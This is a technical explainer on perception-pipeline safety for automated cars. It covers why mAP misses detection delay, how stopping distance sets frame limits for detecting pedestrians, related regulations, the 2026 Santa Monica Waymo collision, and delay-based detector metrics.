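# Object-Detection Safety in Perception Pipelines: Timely Detection, Classification, Localisation and Tracking

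## How a perception pipeline reports objects, and four ways it can fail

Object detection means finding and locating objects of known kinds, such as people, cars or bicycles, in images or other sensor data. Automated cars and mobile robots depend on it. Several times a second, a chain of programs called the perception pipeline produces a list of objects with each one's type, position and speed. The driving software mostly works from this list. If the list omits a person or places her two metres from where she is, the machine drives as if the list were correct.

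A pipeline's object list can be wrong in four ways, with quite different consequences on the road. The pipeline can report a new object too late, assign it the wrong class, or put it in the wrong place. It can also report an object correctly at first, then lose it or misjudge its motion. One overall accuracy score is therefore not enough to judge whether the list is good enough, and a safety argument may need a separate guarantee against each failure.

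### From the sensor to the brake

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 30 m ahead of an automated car. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes how information about her would reach the brake in Autoware 2.0.0, an open-source driving system.

A lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points, while a camera produces an image. A frame is one such reading together with the perception output computed from it. The detector processes each frame and returns a list of objects, each with a box around it, a class such as pedestrian or truck, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The pipeline discards objects that score below a confidence threshold. Autoware sets this threshold at 0.35 for its default lidar detector and at 0.2 for one of its camera detectors.

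So far the pedestrian is only a box in a single frame. The tracker links boxes over time. For each object it follows, it keeps a track, which is a record of the object's linked detections and its estimated position and velocity. When new detections arrive, Autoware's tracker predicts where its tracked objects are at the time of those detections, matches tracks with detections, updates the matched tracks, deletes old or overlapping ones, and starts new tracks from the unmatched detections. The pedestrian is new, so her detection starts a track. Because a single detection might be a stray reflection, trackers commonly have a confirmation rule that sets when repeated detections become a track the rest of the system may act on. If the detector later misses her for a frame or two, the tracker can continue her track by prediction alone, which engineers call coasting.

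A prediction program then extends the tracks into likely paths; Autoware's uses the lanes on its map to do this. The planner, which chooses the car's own path and speed, receives the objects with their predicted paths. One of these paths crosses the car's lane, so the planner lowers the target speed and the control software applies the brakes. Autoware's tracker publishes its list ten times a second, and the examples below also assume ten frames a second.

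The planner does not always rely on the object list alone. According to Autoware's *Perception component design*, it also receives the sensor points that come from obstacles and a grid that marks blind spots. A pedestrian missing from the list may therefore still appear as a cluster of points that the car must not hit. This makes a missed detection less dangerous, but the planner still needs the list because the points alone carry no class, identity or predicted path.

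### Matching, counting and average precision

To test a detector, people first annotate recorded frames with the true boxes and classes, called the ground truth. A program then compares the detector's output with the ground truth, usually under the rule described in *TIDE*, a toolbox for analysing detection errors (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020). A detection matches a true object if the classes agree and the boxes overlap enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and the usual minimum is 0.5. Each true object can match at most one detection, so if several qualify, the one with the largest overlap is the match. Unmatched detections, including any duplicates, count as false alarms, and unmatched true objects count as misses.

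Take an invented test with four pedestrians, A to D, and five boxes of the class "pedestrian", sorted by confidence:

| Confidence | What the box covers | IoU | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Pedestrian A | 0.82 | match | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | Pedestrian B | 0.74 | match | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | A litter bin | 0 | false alarm | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
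| 0.50 | Pedestrian C | 0.61 | match | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.30 | Pedestrian A again | 0.55 | false alarm | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that have a match. Both depend on the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.35, the first four boxes remain, and precision and recall are both 0.75. Raising the threshold to 0.55 would remove pedestrian C and reduce recall to 0.50, while lowering it to 0.2 would add the duplicate box without raising recall.

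Average precision (AP) summarises the whole table in one number, so no threshold has to be chosen. It is the area under a curve that plots, for each level of recall, the best precision available at that recall or higher. Here precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then zero, because no threshold detects pedestrian D. AP is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes and, on some benchmarks, over several IoU minimums.

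Suppose the detector put a box around pedestrian D with an IoU of 0.85 but classified her as a cyclist. The matching rule would count her as missed, exactly as if the detector had reported nothing, and would also count the box as a false alarm for the cyclist class. For a car that has to brake, a misclassified pedestrian is very different from an undetected one. Bolya and colleagues built their toolbox because mAP combines such errors into one score. The toolbox sorts errors into six types: wrong class, poor placement, both at once, duplicate boxes, boxes on background, and objects missed outright. It then measures how much mAP would rise if each type alone were eliminated. AP also gives every missed object the same weight. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane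 lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course.

All six error types describe a single image, so they don't account for time. AP doesn't either, as Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) pointed out in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* with two hypothetical detectors. Suppose a pedestrian is visible for 20 frames. One detector finds her in every other frame, starting with the second. The other finds her only in the last ten. Neither raises a false alarm. Each has ten matches and ten misses, so both have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an AP of 0.5. But the alternating detector first reports her one frame after she appears, and the late detector ten frames after. At 10 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 1.4 m in the first case and almost 14 m in the second.

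However, the alternating detector does worse if the tracker needs detections in two consecutive frames to confirm a track. The tracker then never confirms a track with the alternating detector but confirms one in frame 12 with the late detector, a difference that AP also does not reflect.

mAP shows the same insensitivity with real detectors. Mao and colleagues deleted the first five detections of every object from an ordinary image detector's output on video, and its mAP fell from 0.64 to 0.63. A developer who looks only at mAP would hardly notice that every object is now reported later.

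Miss rates and false-alarm rates do not distinguish the alternating detector from the late one either, because both rates are identical for the two detectors. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, looked at a draft of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. The draft required manufacturers to report at least these two rates to show acceptable perception performance, and left other metrics optional.

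### Four properties

Stating the requirements separately takes two more terms. An object's birth is the first frame in which it is visible enough that the system must detect it. The frame limit is the largest number of frames that may pass between birth and first detection if the machine is still to avoid harm. For a given object, then:

- Timely detection holds if the detector reports the object, under any class and with a box that overlaps it at least loosely, no later than the frame limit after its birth.
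- Correct classification holds if the detector's first report of the object gives its true class.
- Accurate localisation holds if, in every frame in which the detector reports the object, the position and size of the box differ from the ground truth by no more than a stated tolerance.
- Reliable tracking holds if the tracker forms a confirmed track within an allotted number of frames after the first detection and keeps that one track on the object, with the velocity error below a stated bound, until the object no longer matters to the machine.

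Detection gives the planner an object to react to and determines when it can begin to react. The class indicates how the object may move next, and so how much room to leave. The box marks where free space ends. The track supplies the object's velocity and is used to predict whether two paths will cross.

All four sentences are only about real objects, so a detector could satisfy timely detection simply by reporting an object everywhere, and a car using it would never move. A useful version of these guarantees must therefore also cap false alarms, and Mao and colleagues include such a cap in their measure of delay for this reason.

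### Why none of the four implies another

For each property there is an easy case in which it alone fails. Let the frame limit be five frames.

A child runs out between two cars. The detector first reports her in the ninth frame after she appears. From then on, the class is correct, the box is tight, and the track is steady with the correct velocity. Only timely detection has failed, but the approaching car may already be too close to stop.

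A road worker stands still at the edge of the lane. The detector reports him in the second frame with an accurate box, and the track correctly shows zero velocity, but the class is "traffic cone". The planner gives him the clearance it would give a cone, and he steps back into the vehicle's path.

For localisation, take a parked lorry 10 m long whose rear end is hard to make out. Detection is prompt, the class is right and the track is stable at zero velocity, but the box leaves out the last 1.5 m. A planner that aims to stop 1 m behind the box will drive the car half a metre into the lorry. (The IoU is 0.85, so the usual matching rule counts this as a good detection.)

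Finally, two cyclists cross in front of the car, one riding towards its lane and one away from it. The detector finds both in every frame, with the right class and accurate boxes. As they pass each other, the tracker attaches each new box to the wrong track. For the next few frames, it assigns the cyclist entering the lane the velocity of the one leaving it, so the planner receives no indication that the car should slow down.

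Classification, localisation and tracking are conditions only on objects that the detector has reported. If it never reports the child, all three conditions hold trivially for her, because there is no class, box or track to be wrong. Good figures for these properties are therefore worth little without a guarantee of detection.

Working pipelines already handle some of these properties separately. For example, Autoware can group lidar points into clusters and pass them on as objects without a class label. Its tracker may start tracks from these clusters but does not rely on their size or orientation, so a cluster can serve as evidence that an object exists even when its class and extent are uncertain.

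Class belongs on the list because a classification guarantee lets a planner assume less than the worst about how an object could move. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021), which proposes a safety metric for detectors, argues correctly that a car which does assume the worst does not strictly need the class to avoid a collision. But such a car would have to crawl past roadworks in case a traffic cone moved into its path, and the same paper grants that many path-planning tasks do need the class.

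The four failures are logically separate but not always independent, because one can cause another. For instance, Autoware uses a static type of track for objects of its class HAZARD. If it gave a pedestrian that label and the pedestrian then began to walk, it would probably report the wrong velocity as well as the wrong class. The cases above show only that evidence for three of the properties is never evidence for the fourth.

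### Existence, class and state, and what a time limit adds

Hoss and colleagues adopt an older division of perception errors into uncertainty about an object's existence, its class and its state, which covers physical quantities such as position, size and speed. Their examples are a road user the system does not detect, a pedestrian classified as a cyclist, and a road user whose estimated velocity is too low.

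The four properties follow this division with two changes. One change is to split state into localisation and tracking, because its parts become available at different times. In ROS's *Object*, a message definition from a widely used family of robot software, only position, orientation and shape can count as valid for an object seen in a single frame, while velocity and acceleration require an object linked across several frames. Localisation covers position, orientation and shape, and tracking covers velocity and acceleration, along with the continuity of identity needed to estimate velocity.

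The other change is the time limit. Existence concerns whether an object is on the list at one moment, while timely detection concerns how long the detector keeps missing the object after it first appears. A per-frame miss rate does not measure the length of such a run. If a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. But misses often share a lasting cause, such as a dark coat at night, in which case the same 10% can consist largely of a few people whom the detector misses for seconds at a time.

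*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) already included "sufficient timeliness" in the goal of perception, alongside acceptable uncertainty. The frame limit expresses timeliness as a number that can be tested, but it covers only part of the total lag. Mao and colleagues distinguish the frames that pass before an algorithm registers an object from the time the computer needs to process them, and both delay braking.

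Unlike the other errors, late detection also leaves no trace in the pipeline's output. The object message in Autoware's *Perception* has fields for the probability that the object exists, its class and the probability of that class, its position, velocity and acceleration with their uncertainties, and its shape and predicted paths. It has no field for how long the object was in view before the first report. The planner therefore cannot distinguish a pedestrian detected at once from one missed for a full second, and only a comparison with ground truth after the drive can reveal the delay.

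## How stopping distance sets the limits that perception must meet

How late a detection may come depends on how much road the car needs to stop. If a car travelling at speed v starts to brake after a time t and then slows at a constant rate a, it comes to rest after the distance

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The first term is the road that passes before the brakes act. The second is the braking distance: the car takes v/a seconds to stop and averages half its original speed meanwhile. When an object appears at distance d, braking must therefore begin within

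t = d/v − v/(2a)

This time has to cover the frames in which the detector misses the object, the computation that turns a detection into a braking command, and the build-up of force in the brakes. Let N be the number of frames from the object's birth to its first detection, f the number of frames per second, and t₀ the time for computation and brakes together. The car stops in time if

N/f + t₀ ≤ d/v − v/(2a)

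and the frame limit is the largest whole number N that satisfies this.

### A child 25 metres ahead

A child runs out from between parked cars. When she first appears in a camera frame, she is 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). The car can brake at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, and needs 0.3 s for computation and brake response.

Braking takes 13.8 m. The car covers the other 11.2 m in 0.81 s, and once the 0.3 s is gone, 0.51 s remains for detection. At ten frames a second the frame limit is five. If the detector first reports the child in the fifth frame after her birth, the car stops 11 cm short of her. Later detections end like this:

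| First detection (frames after birth) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 5 | stops 0.1 m short |
| 6 | impact at 15 km/h |
| 7 | impact at 22 km/h |
| 8 | impact at 27 km/h |
| 10 | impact at 35 km/h |
| 15 | impact at 50 km/h, before the brakes act |

The first late frame adds the most to impact speed. Each frame of delay leaves the car another 1.4 m short of the distance it needs to stop, but impact speed grows with the square root of the total shortfall, so each later frame adds less. Missing the limit by a single frame therefore shouldn't be treated as nearly passing.

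The tracker must confirm the child within the five frames so that the planner can respond. If confirmation takes detections in two consecutive frames, the first detection must come by the fourth frame. If it takes five consecutive detections, the tracker needs a detection in the very first frame.

A faster sensor, running at 30 frames a second, raises the limit to 15 frames, but the detector still has only half a second to detect the child. The extra frames help if the detector's misses are independent from one frame to the next, but hardly at all if it misses the child for a lasting reason such as poor contrast.

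The formula also makes two cautious assumptions, that the child stays in the car's path and that the car does not steer. But the braking it assumes is optimistic for a wet road. If the surface allows only 5 m/s², the limit in this example drops from five frames to one. A developer therefore has to calculate the frame limit for the worst road surface in the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to drive.

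### Slowing down where the view is blocked

Speed affects the limit twice. A slower car needs less road for braking, and it takes longer to cover the road that is left. With the same brakes and the same 0.3 s:

| Speed | Braking distance | Frame limit, child at 25 m | Frame limit, child at 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2.2 m | 38 | 20 |
| 30 km/h | 5.0 m | 21 | 9 |
| 40 km/h | 8.8 m | 11 | 2 |
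| 50 km/h | 13.8 m | 5 | none |
| 60 km/h | 19.8 m | 0 | none |

A limit of zero means the detector must report the child in her birth frame, and "none" means even a report in that frame would be too late. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h raises the limit at 25 m from 5 frames to 21, a gain that few detector improvements would match. The car loses little time if it slows only where it has to. Passing a 50 m row of parked cars takes 6.0 s at 30 km/h, compared with 3.6 s at 50 km/h.

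The calculation also works in reverse. If τ stands for the whole delay before braking, N/f + t₀, the highest safe speed is

v = √(a²τ² + 2ad) − aτ

If tests support a guarantee of detection within ten frames but no sooner, τ is 1.3 s, and a car can drive at up to 42 km/h where a child might appear 25 m ahead. A planner that has a map of where its view is blocked, such as Autoware's grid of blind spots, could choose its speed this way, so that the car never depends on faster detection than its detector can provide.

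If a child steps out 5 m ahead, a car can stop in time only from 23 km/h or less, even if its detector never misses a frame. Cars in ordinary traffic don't slow to that speed beside every parked van, so someone has to decide which hidden pedestrians the guarantee covers, and that decision affects the frame limit as much as the brakes do.

### Position errors use up the same distance

Suppose the detector reports the child promptly but places her a metre farther away than she is. If the car brakes with full force as soon as it detects her, it stops at the same point despite the error. But a planner that brakes only as hard as necessary will aim for a stopping point a metre too far on. To be safe, it has to reduce d by the largest expected position error.

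At 50 km/h a vehicle covers a metre in 0.07 s, so allowing for one metre of position error lowers the frame limit from five to four. Allowing for two metres lowers it to three. At 30 km/h one metre lowers the limit from 21 to 19, which hardly matters. Delay and position error reduce the same margin, so a developer can tolerate more of one by tolerating less of the other.

Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi (2023), in *How Does Perception Affect Safety*, combine delay, misses and position error in a single calculation for a robot arm working beside a person. They model the robot's gripper and the person's hand as two spheres approaching each other at constant velocity, and calculate how far the gripper can travel before the spheres touch. They then subtract the distance the gripper covers during the robot's response time and an allowance for error in the hand's reported position.

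They derive the allowance from the IoU. If a square box of side s is displaced by b both sideways and vertically, then

b = s·(1 − √(2·IoU/(1 + IoU)))

so an IoU of 0.75 means a displacement of about 7% of the side in each direction. (The paper uses the hand's radius for s. A box around the whole hand has sides twice as long, so the allowance is probably half of what it should be.) The distance that remains, divided by the distance covered while the computer processes one frame, gives the number of frames m in which the robot can still detect the hand. The probability of a collision is then (1 − recall) to the power m.

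Zhang and colleagues inserted measured values for three versions of YOLOv7, a widely used image detector. The most accurate version, D6, had a recall of 90.4% and took 49 ms per frame, while the least accurate, W6, had a recall of 89.0% and took 30 ms. D6 was nevertheless the most dangerous in their calculations. When a gripper and hand were on a collision course and 0.25 to 0.5 m apart, the average collision probability was 0.55 with D6 and 0.46 with W6. Processing a single frame would reduce the probability to about 0.1, so an average of 0.55 implies that in at least half of these situations D6 does not finish even one frame in time.

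The team then made the detector faster by processing only the part of the image around the object's last known position. This cut D6's time per frame by 27% and its collision probability in the critical situations by 11%, but lowered its recall by 1.2 percentage points.

All of these probabilities were calculated without moving a robot. The recall figures come from 79 videos of everyday objects, which the team selected partly because the detector could already find most of the objects in them. The formula also treats misses in successive frames as independent. A more realistic assumption would make all three probabilities higher, but D6 would probably still come last because its main problem is that it is slow.

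### The frame rate a situation requires

The example of the child assumed ten frames a second. But processing frames takes computing power, and a car with a dozen cameras may not have enough to run them all at their full frame rate. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) calculates the lowest frame rate each camera needs for the car to still be able to avoid a collision.

For each nearby road user, one method uses the predicted path to find the longest processing time per frame that still lets the car brake in time. It starts at one second and works down in steps of 33 ms. A processing time is acceptable if reaction and braking together use at most 90% of the gap and the car ends up no faster than 90% of the other road user's speed. The calculation assumes braking of at least 4.9 m/s². Reaction time includes confirming the object over five frames, so each extra millisecond of processing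 per frame adds six milliseconds to the reaction. The most urgent road user in a camera's view determines that camera's minimum frame rate.

The team tested the method on NVIDIA's driving software in nine simulated scenarios, at fixed rates from 1 to 30 frames a second. In the hardest scenario, the vehicle ahead swerves out of the lane and reveals a stationary obstacle, with traffic on both sides, so the car can only brake. The car avoided the obstacle with 2 frames a second at 20 mph, but needed 6 at 40 mph. Five of the nine scenarios, including two at 70 mph, ended without a collision even at 1 frame a second, because the other vehicles were already in view and left enough room.

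The calculated minimum frame rate was above the rate the car needed in every scenario, but the margin varied a good deal. In the 40 mph scenario, one set of runs gave an estimate of 6.5 frames a second against a true requirement of 6, which is close for a method meant as a safety check. The three cameras together never needed more than 32 frames a second, 36% of the 90 that the standard setting would process.

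Six frames a second may not be enough for the child behind the parked cars. Hsiao and colleagues consider only road users that the software has already detected, leaving hidden and not-yet-detected ones to future work, and they assume that the detector makes no errors in the frames it processes. At six frames a second, the half-second available for the child allows only three frames, so confirmation over five frames would take too long even if the detector found her at once.

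### Where the detector has to look

The stopping formula covers an object in the car's path. At a junction, the car must also detect vehicles that are well to one side but could reach its path by the time it gets there. *CODEI* (Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues, 2025) uses the checks a car's planner makes to work out where the car has to watch.

Many planners search for a route by checking whether the car would hit anything if it were at a given position at a given moment, say 1.5 s from now. Milojevic and colleagues record these checks in simulation. For each check, they calculate the current positions and headings from which another vehicle could collide with the car at that moment, given how fast it can accelerate and turn. They discard starting points that would require, for example, driving against the traffic. The detector has to cover all the remaining starting points.

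A detector covers a position if its rates of misses and false alarms there are both below a chosen threshold. The team used nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, to estimate these rates for real lidars and cameras, and took the pessimistic end of each confidence interval. An optimisation program then selected the set of sensors that covered every required position while minimising a chosen quantity, which could be price, weight, power or computation.

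The case study used 205 traffic scenarios in dry and rainy weather, by day and by night. Raising the nominal speed from 30 to 50 km/h enlarged the area to be covered and raised the requirements on the sensor set, because the car had to detect other vehicles farther away. Extending the planner's time horizon from one second to two had the same effects. Ruling out cars approaching from the left and from behind made the sensors cheaper. For the most difficult set of scenarios, every solution included at least one lidar.

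Setting requirements this way usefully leaves out places that don't matter to the car, but any gap in the planner's checks carries over into the requirements. A planner that looks one second ahead at 50 km/h checks only about the next 14 m for stationary obstacles, while the car in the example needs 18 m to stop even when it detects the obstacle immediately. A detector could therefore meet every requirement derived from that planner and still report a stopped lorry too late, so the stopping distance is worth keeping as a separate minimum for detection range.

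Milojevic and colleagues also treat each frame independently, with no tracker to cover a missed detection, and their scenarios include five types of vehicle but no pedestrians. Their map shows where detection must be reliable but gives no frame limit, so it can complement the calculation for the child but not replace it.

### What the rules for cars and machines imply

Regulators set few explicit limits on detection time, but some follow from the braking they require. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically. In the version that took effect in 2021, such a car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead of it, provided the time to collision is longer than

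v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. Multiplied by v, this is the stopping formula again, with braking of 6 m/s² and 0.35 s before the brakes act. The 0.35 s counts from the moment the other vehicle is about 0.3 m into the lane, and the duty applies only if its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s before that. The system therefore has about 1.07 s altogether. With 0.3 s for computation and brakes, that leaves seven frames at ten frames a second.

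FMVSS 127, the US rule on automatic emergency braking, specifies the outcome and leaves the detection time to the manufacturer. In one test in the rule as issued in 2024, a child-sized dummy runs out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h while the test car approaches at up to 50 km/h, and the car must not touch it. With the brakes of the running example, the dummy would have to be in view for 1.3 s before the point of collision to leave any time for missed frames, and it covers 1.8 m in that time.

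Around machinery, a person usually approaches and the machine has to stop. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance between a protective device and the hazard at S = K·T + C. K is the speed of approach, 1.6 m/s for someone walking, and T is the time from detection until the machine is at rest. C allows for how far a person can reach past the device before it reacts. If the protective device is a camera running at ten frames a second, each frame it may miss adds 16 cm to the minimum distance.

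### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, she had got out of a car waiting in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h), where the limit was 25 mph. It braked but struck her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

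Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, according to Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both brake at 7 m/s², the difference in impact speed means the car started braking 0.3 s earlier than the driver would have. The Robot Report objected that the comparison is hard to verify because Waymo had released no video. The NTSB has video from the car but has so far given neither an impact speed nor a detection time.

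If Waymo's account is right, the frame limit in this case had fallen below zero. The detector could not have reported the girl any sooner, and the car still hit her. Only a lower speed could have prevented the collision, and by Waymo's figures, 2 mph less would have been enough. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph took a distance proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, while a complete stop from 15 mph takes a distance proportional to 15², or 225. A car at 15 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching her, whatever the delay and braking strength were, as long as both stayed the same. According to the NTSB, a school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 12 m before the point of impact.

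Waymo's comparison with a human driver places the driver in the same situation and does not consider one who had already slowed down. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has taken up that point. The notice that opened its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and questions whether the car exercised appropriate caution in such surroundings. NHTSA has also asked Waymo how its cars detect children and groups of children, and requested video of the 30 seconds before contact, the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. That material should show how many frames passed between the girl's first appearance and the car's first reaction to her.

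## Detecting a new object within a bounded number of frames

Checking a detector against the frame limit means counting the frames between the one in which each object appears and the one in which the detector first reports it. The result depends on how those two frames are defined. A detector with an excellent average delay can still report a few objects much too late.

### When an object is born

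When the child runs out between the parked cars, only a foot or the edge of a sleeve shows at first. If she moves at 5 km/h and measures 40 cm in the direction she is running, half of her is visible 0.14 s after the first sliver appears, and in that time a car at 50 km/h covers 2 m. A tester who starts counting when she is half visible will measure a delay one or two frames shorter than a tester who starts at the first sliver, even with the same detector. Either choice is defensible as long as the stopping calculation uses her distance at the moment counting starts.

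Datasets use a fixed rule to decide when an object first counts as present. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) annotates an object if at least one lidar or radar point falls on it. This rule is strict, since one point gives a detector very little to recognise a pedestrian from, and it makes some early misses unavoidable. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) lists the decisions a tester has to write down, such as how much of an object must be hidden before it counts as occluded, and how far away an object may be and still matter. For example, a test may count a cyclist behind a truck as missed if the system ought to remember her from earlier frames, or leave her out if the planner assumes anyway that someone could be there.

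A test also needs a rule for objects that disappear and return. Mao and colleagues treat an object as new if it has been out of sight for more than ten consecutive frames, which added 111 births to their test set. The ten-frame threshold is convenient but has no particular link to safety. A safety test could instead count a pedestrian's return from behind a van as a birth if the tracker has already deleted her track, because the system then has to detect her again.

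Most measurements treat the first annotated frame as the object's birth. *Minimum Delay Object Detection from Video* (Lao and Sundaramoorthi, 2019) does this with KITTI, a set of road videos annotated in every frame. In nuScenes, annotators labelled only two frames a second, so an object may have been visible for almost half a second before its first box. Interpolation can fill the gaps between boxes but not the gap before the first one, and half a second is the child's entire frame limit. The first annotated frame also can't be used as the birth of an object already in view when a recording begins. Most clips in ImageNet VID, a large video dataset, show the same objects from start to finish, so Mao and colleagues selected 120 clips in which at least one object enters later.

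Event cameras, whose pixels report changes in brightness as they happen, might allow a more physical definition of the starting point. *Neuromorphic Object Detection* (2026), a survey of detectors for these cameras, proposes counting from the moment an object first triggers events. That moment does not depend on an annotator's judgement, but it does not show when the object has become recognisable, because the first few events may carry as little information as a single lidar point.

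### Undecided frames and computing time

The stopping formula has separate terms for the number of frames in which the detector has not yet reported the object (N) and for computing time (t₀). A test of N must therefore exclude computing time, or the formula will include it twice.

Hoss describes how the choice of time stamp determines whether computing time affects the result. If the tester stamps each object list with the time of the sensor reading, computing time has no effect. If the tester uses the time when the planner receives the list, a slow detector gets extra misses when each object first appears. nuScenes uses the first method, which is the right one for the frame bound N. The second suits a test of the whole system, where only the total lag matters.

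*CorrDiff* (2025) uses a version of the second method, known as streaming evaluation. If a detector takes longer than the 33 ms between frames, its last output is compared with several ground-truth frames in a row, and the boxes no longer line up with the objects. The score is still mAP, so it penalises slow computation but barely penalises late first detections. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) also includes time in its metrics, on the grounds that mAP may not reflect how a detector performs on a moving robot.

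### The delay if misses are independent

In the simplest model, the detector reports a visible object with the same probability p in every frame, whatever happened in the frames before. Let m be the average number of frames up to and including the first detection. One frame always passes, and with probability 1 − p it is a miss and the situation starts afresh, so

m = 1 + (1 − p)·m, which gives m = 1/p

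The delay counts only the frames after the birth frame, so its mean is 1/p − 1. That is 0.11 frames at p = 0.9, one frame at p = 0.5 and nine at p = 0.1. The probability of missing the object in all of the first k frames is (1 − p)^k.

Confirmation adds to this. Suppose the tracker requires r detections in a row before the planner may act. It first has to reach r − 1 in a row and then needs one more frame, and if that frame is a miss, the count returns to zero. Writing F(r) for the average number of frames,

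F(r) = (F(r − 1) + 1)/p = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^r

Three consecutive detections therefore take 3.7 frames on average at p = 0.9, and 14 at p = 0.5. The table also gives the share of births that each rule confirms too late to meet a five-frame limit, which allows six frames including the birth frame.

| Confirmation rule | Mean frames, p = 0.9 | Mean frames, p = 0.5 | Too late, p = 0.9 | Too late, p = 0.5 |
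|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detection | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.0001% | 1.6% |
| Two in a row | 2.3 | 6.0 | 0.4% | 33% |
| Three in a row | 3.7 | 14.0 | 5% | 69% |
| Any three | 3.3 | 6.0 | 0.1% | 34% |

A detector with a per-frame detection probability of p = 0.9 misses the child in all six frames once in a million appearances. If confirmation requires three detections in a row, her detection reaches the planner too late in one appearance out of 20. Almost all of that risk comes from the confirmation rule, and testing the detector alone would not reveal it.

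Accepting any three detections, in a row or not, removes most of the risk at p = 0.9 but creates more false tracks. If false alarms occur independently at a given spot in 1% of frames, the looser rule makes a false track there within six frames about five times as likely. The probability is still only 20 in a million, but a car monitors many spots. Real false alarms can also persist across frames, just as misses do, so a poster of a person on a bus shelter will pass any of these rules.

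### Objects that stay hard to detect

At a miss rate of 10%, the chance of five straight misses is one in 100,000 only if the misses are independent. For the child, five straight misses already mean failure if the tracker needs two consecutive detections.

Now suppose that 1% of objects are hard, and the detector misses them in 90% of frames. It misses the rest in 9.2% of frames, so the overall miss rate is still 10%. About 0.6% of new objects (0.01 × 0.9⁵) are then missed in all of their first five frames, nearly 600 times as many as when every object has a 10% miss rate. Practically all of them are hard objects. The average delay rises only from 0.11 to 0.19 frames.

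Measured delays have a tail of this kind. Mao and colleagues fitted the independent model to three detectors and compared its predictions with the observed delays. For Faster R-CNN, a standard image detector, the model predicted that 0.4% of objects would take more than 100 frames to detect, and the actual share was 3.6%. For R-FCN, it predicted 5.3% and the actual share was 10.2%. The objects that R-FCN took more than 100 frames to detect were typically blurred, partly hidden or very low in resolution.

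Many objects are hard to see when they first appear. A car coming over a hill starts as a few pixels, and a child between parked cars starts out mostly hidden. The per-frame detection probability is therefore probably lower just after an object appears than on average over its whole time in view, and a developer who puts the overall recall into the formulas above will underestimate the detection delay.

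### Average delay

Mao and colleagues defined average delay, a single score that can rank detectors much as AP does. For one confidence threshold, they count the frames before each object is detected, cap each count at 30, and take the mean. The cap keeps a few extreme objects from dominating the mean. They also justify the cap by arguing that a very late detection no longer matters to the application.

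To compare detectors fairly, they fix the ratio of false alarms to true objects, which correct detections cannot influence. They don't fix precision because a detector can raise it by becoming more confident about objects that have long been in view. That would permit a lower threshold and so appear to shorten the delay, even if the detector were no better in the early frames. They measure the mean delay D at six values of the ratio, from 0.1 to 3.2, and convert each delay to a detection probability, 1/(D + 1). They then average the six probabilities and convert that average, p, back to a delay, 1/p − 1, which is the final score.

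Average delay reflects late detection better than mAP does. Deleting the first five detections of every object raised average delay from 9.0 to 13.8 frames but barely changed mAP. In the reverse test, raising the confidence of detections made more than 20 frames after an object appeared increased mAP from 0.64 to 0.70 and left average delay almost unchanged, at 8.9.

They then compared ordinary image detectors, which treat each frame separately, with video detectors, which reuse information from other frames to gain accuracy or save computation:

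| Detector | mAP | Average delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|
| R-FCN on every frame | 0.642 | 9.0 |
| R-FCN with features pooled over several frames | 0.675 | 10.2 |
| R-FCN after half the training | 0.567 | 11.2 |
| R-FCN run fully on every tenth frame only | 0.613 | 11.6 |
| Faster R-CNN on every frame | 0.561 | 8.2 |
| Faster R-CNN with a cheaper first stage and a tracker | 0.555 | 9.2 |

Pooling features gives the best mAP in the table but adds more than a frame of delay. In the plotted example, the pooled detector's confidence in a new object rose slowly, while the ordinary detector's fluctuated but crossed the threshold sooner. Running the full network on every tenth frame is clearly more accurate by mAP than using the half-trained detector, but slightly slower to report new objects. Earlier frames help detect only objects that appear in them, not ones that have just arrived.

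A developer who relies on mAP can just as easily overlook changes that reduce detection delay. Faster R-CNN estimates the size of objects from reference boxes. Adding a smaller box left mAP at 0.56 but cut average delay from 8.8 to 8.2 frames, with the largest gain for small objects.

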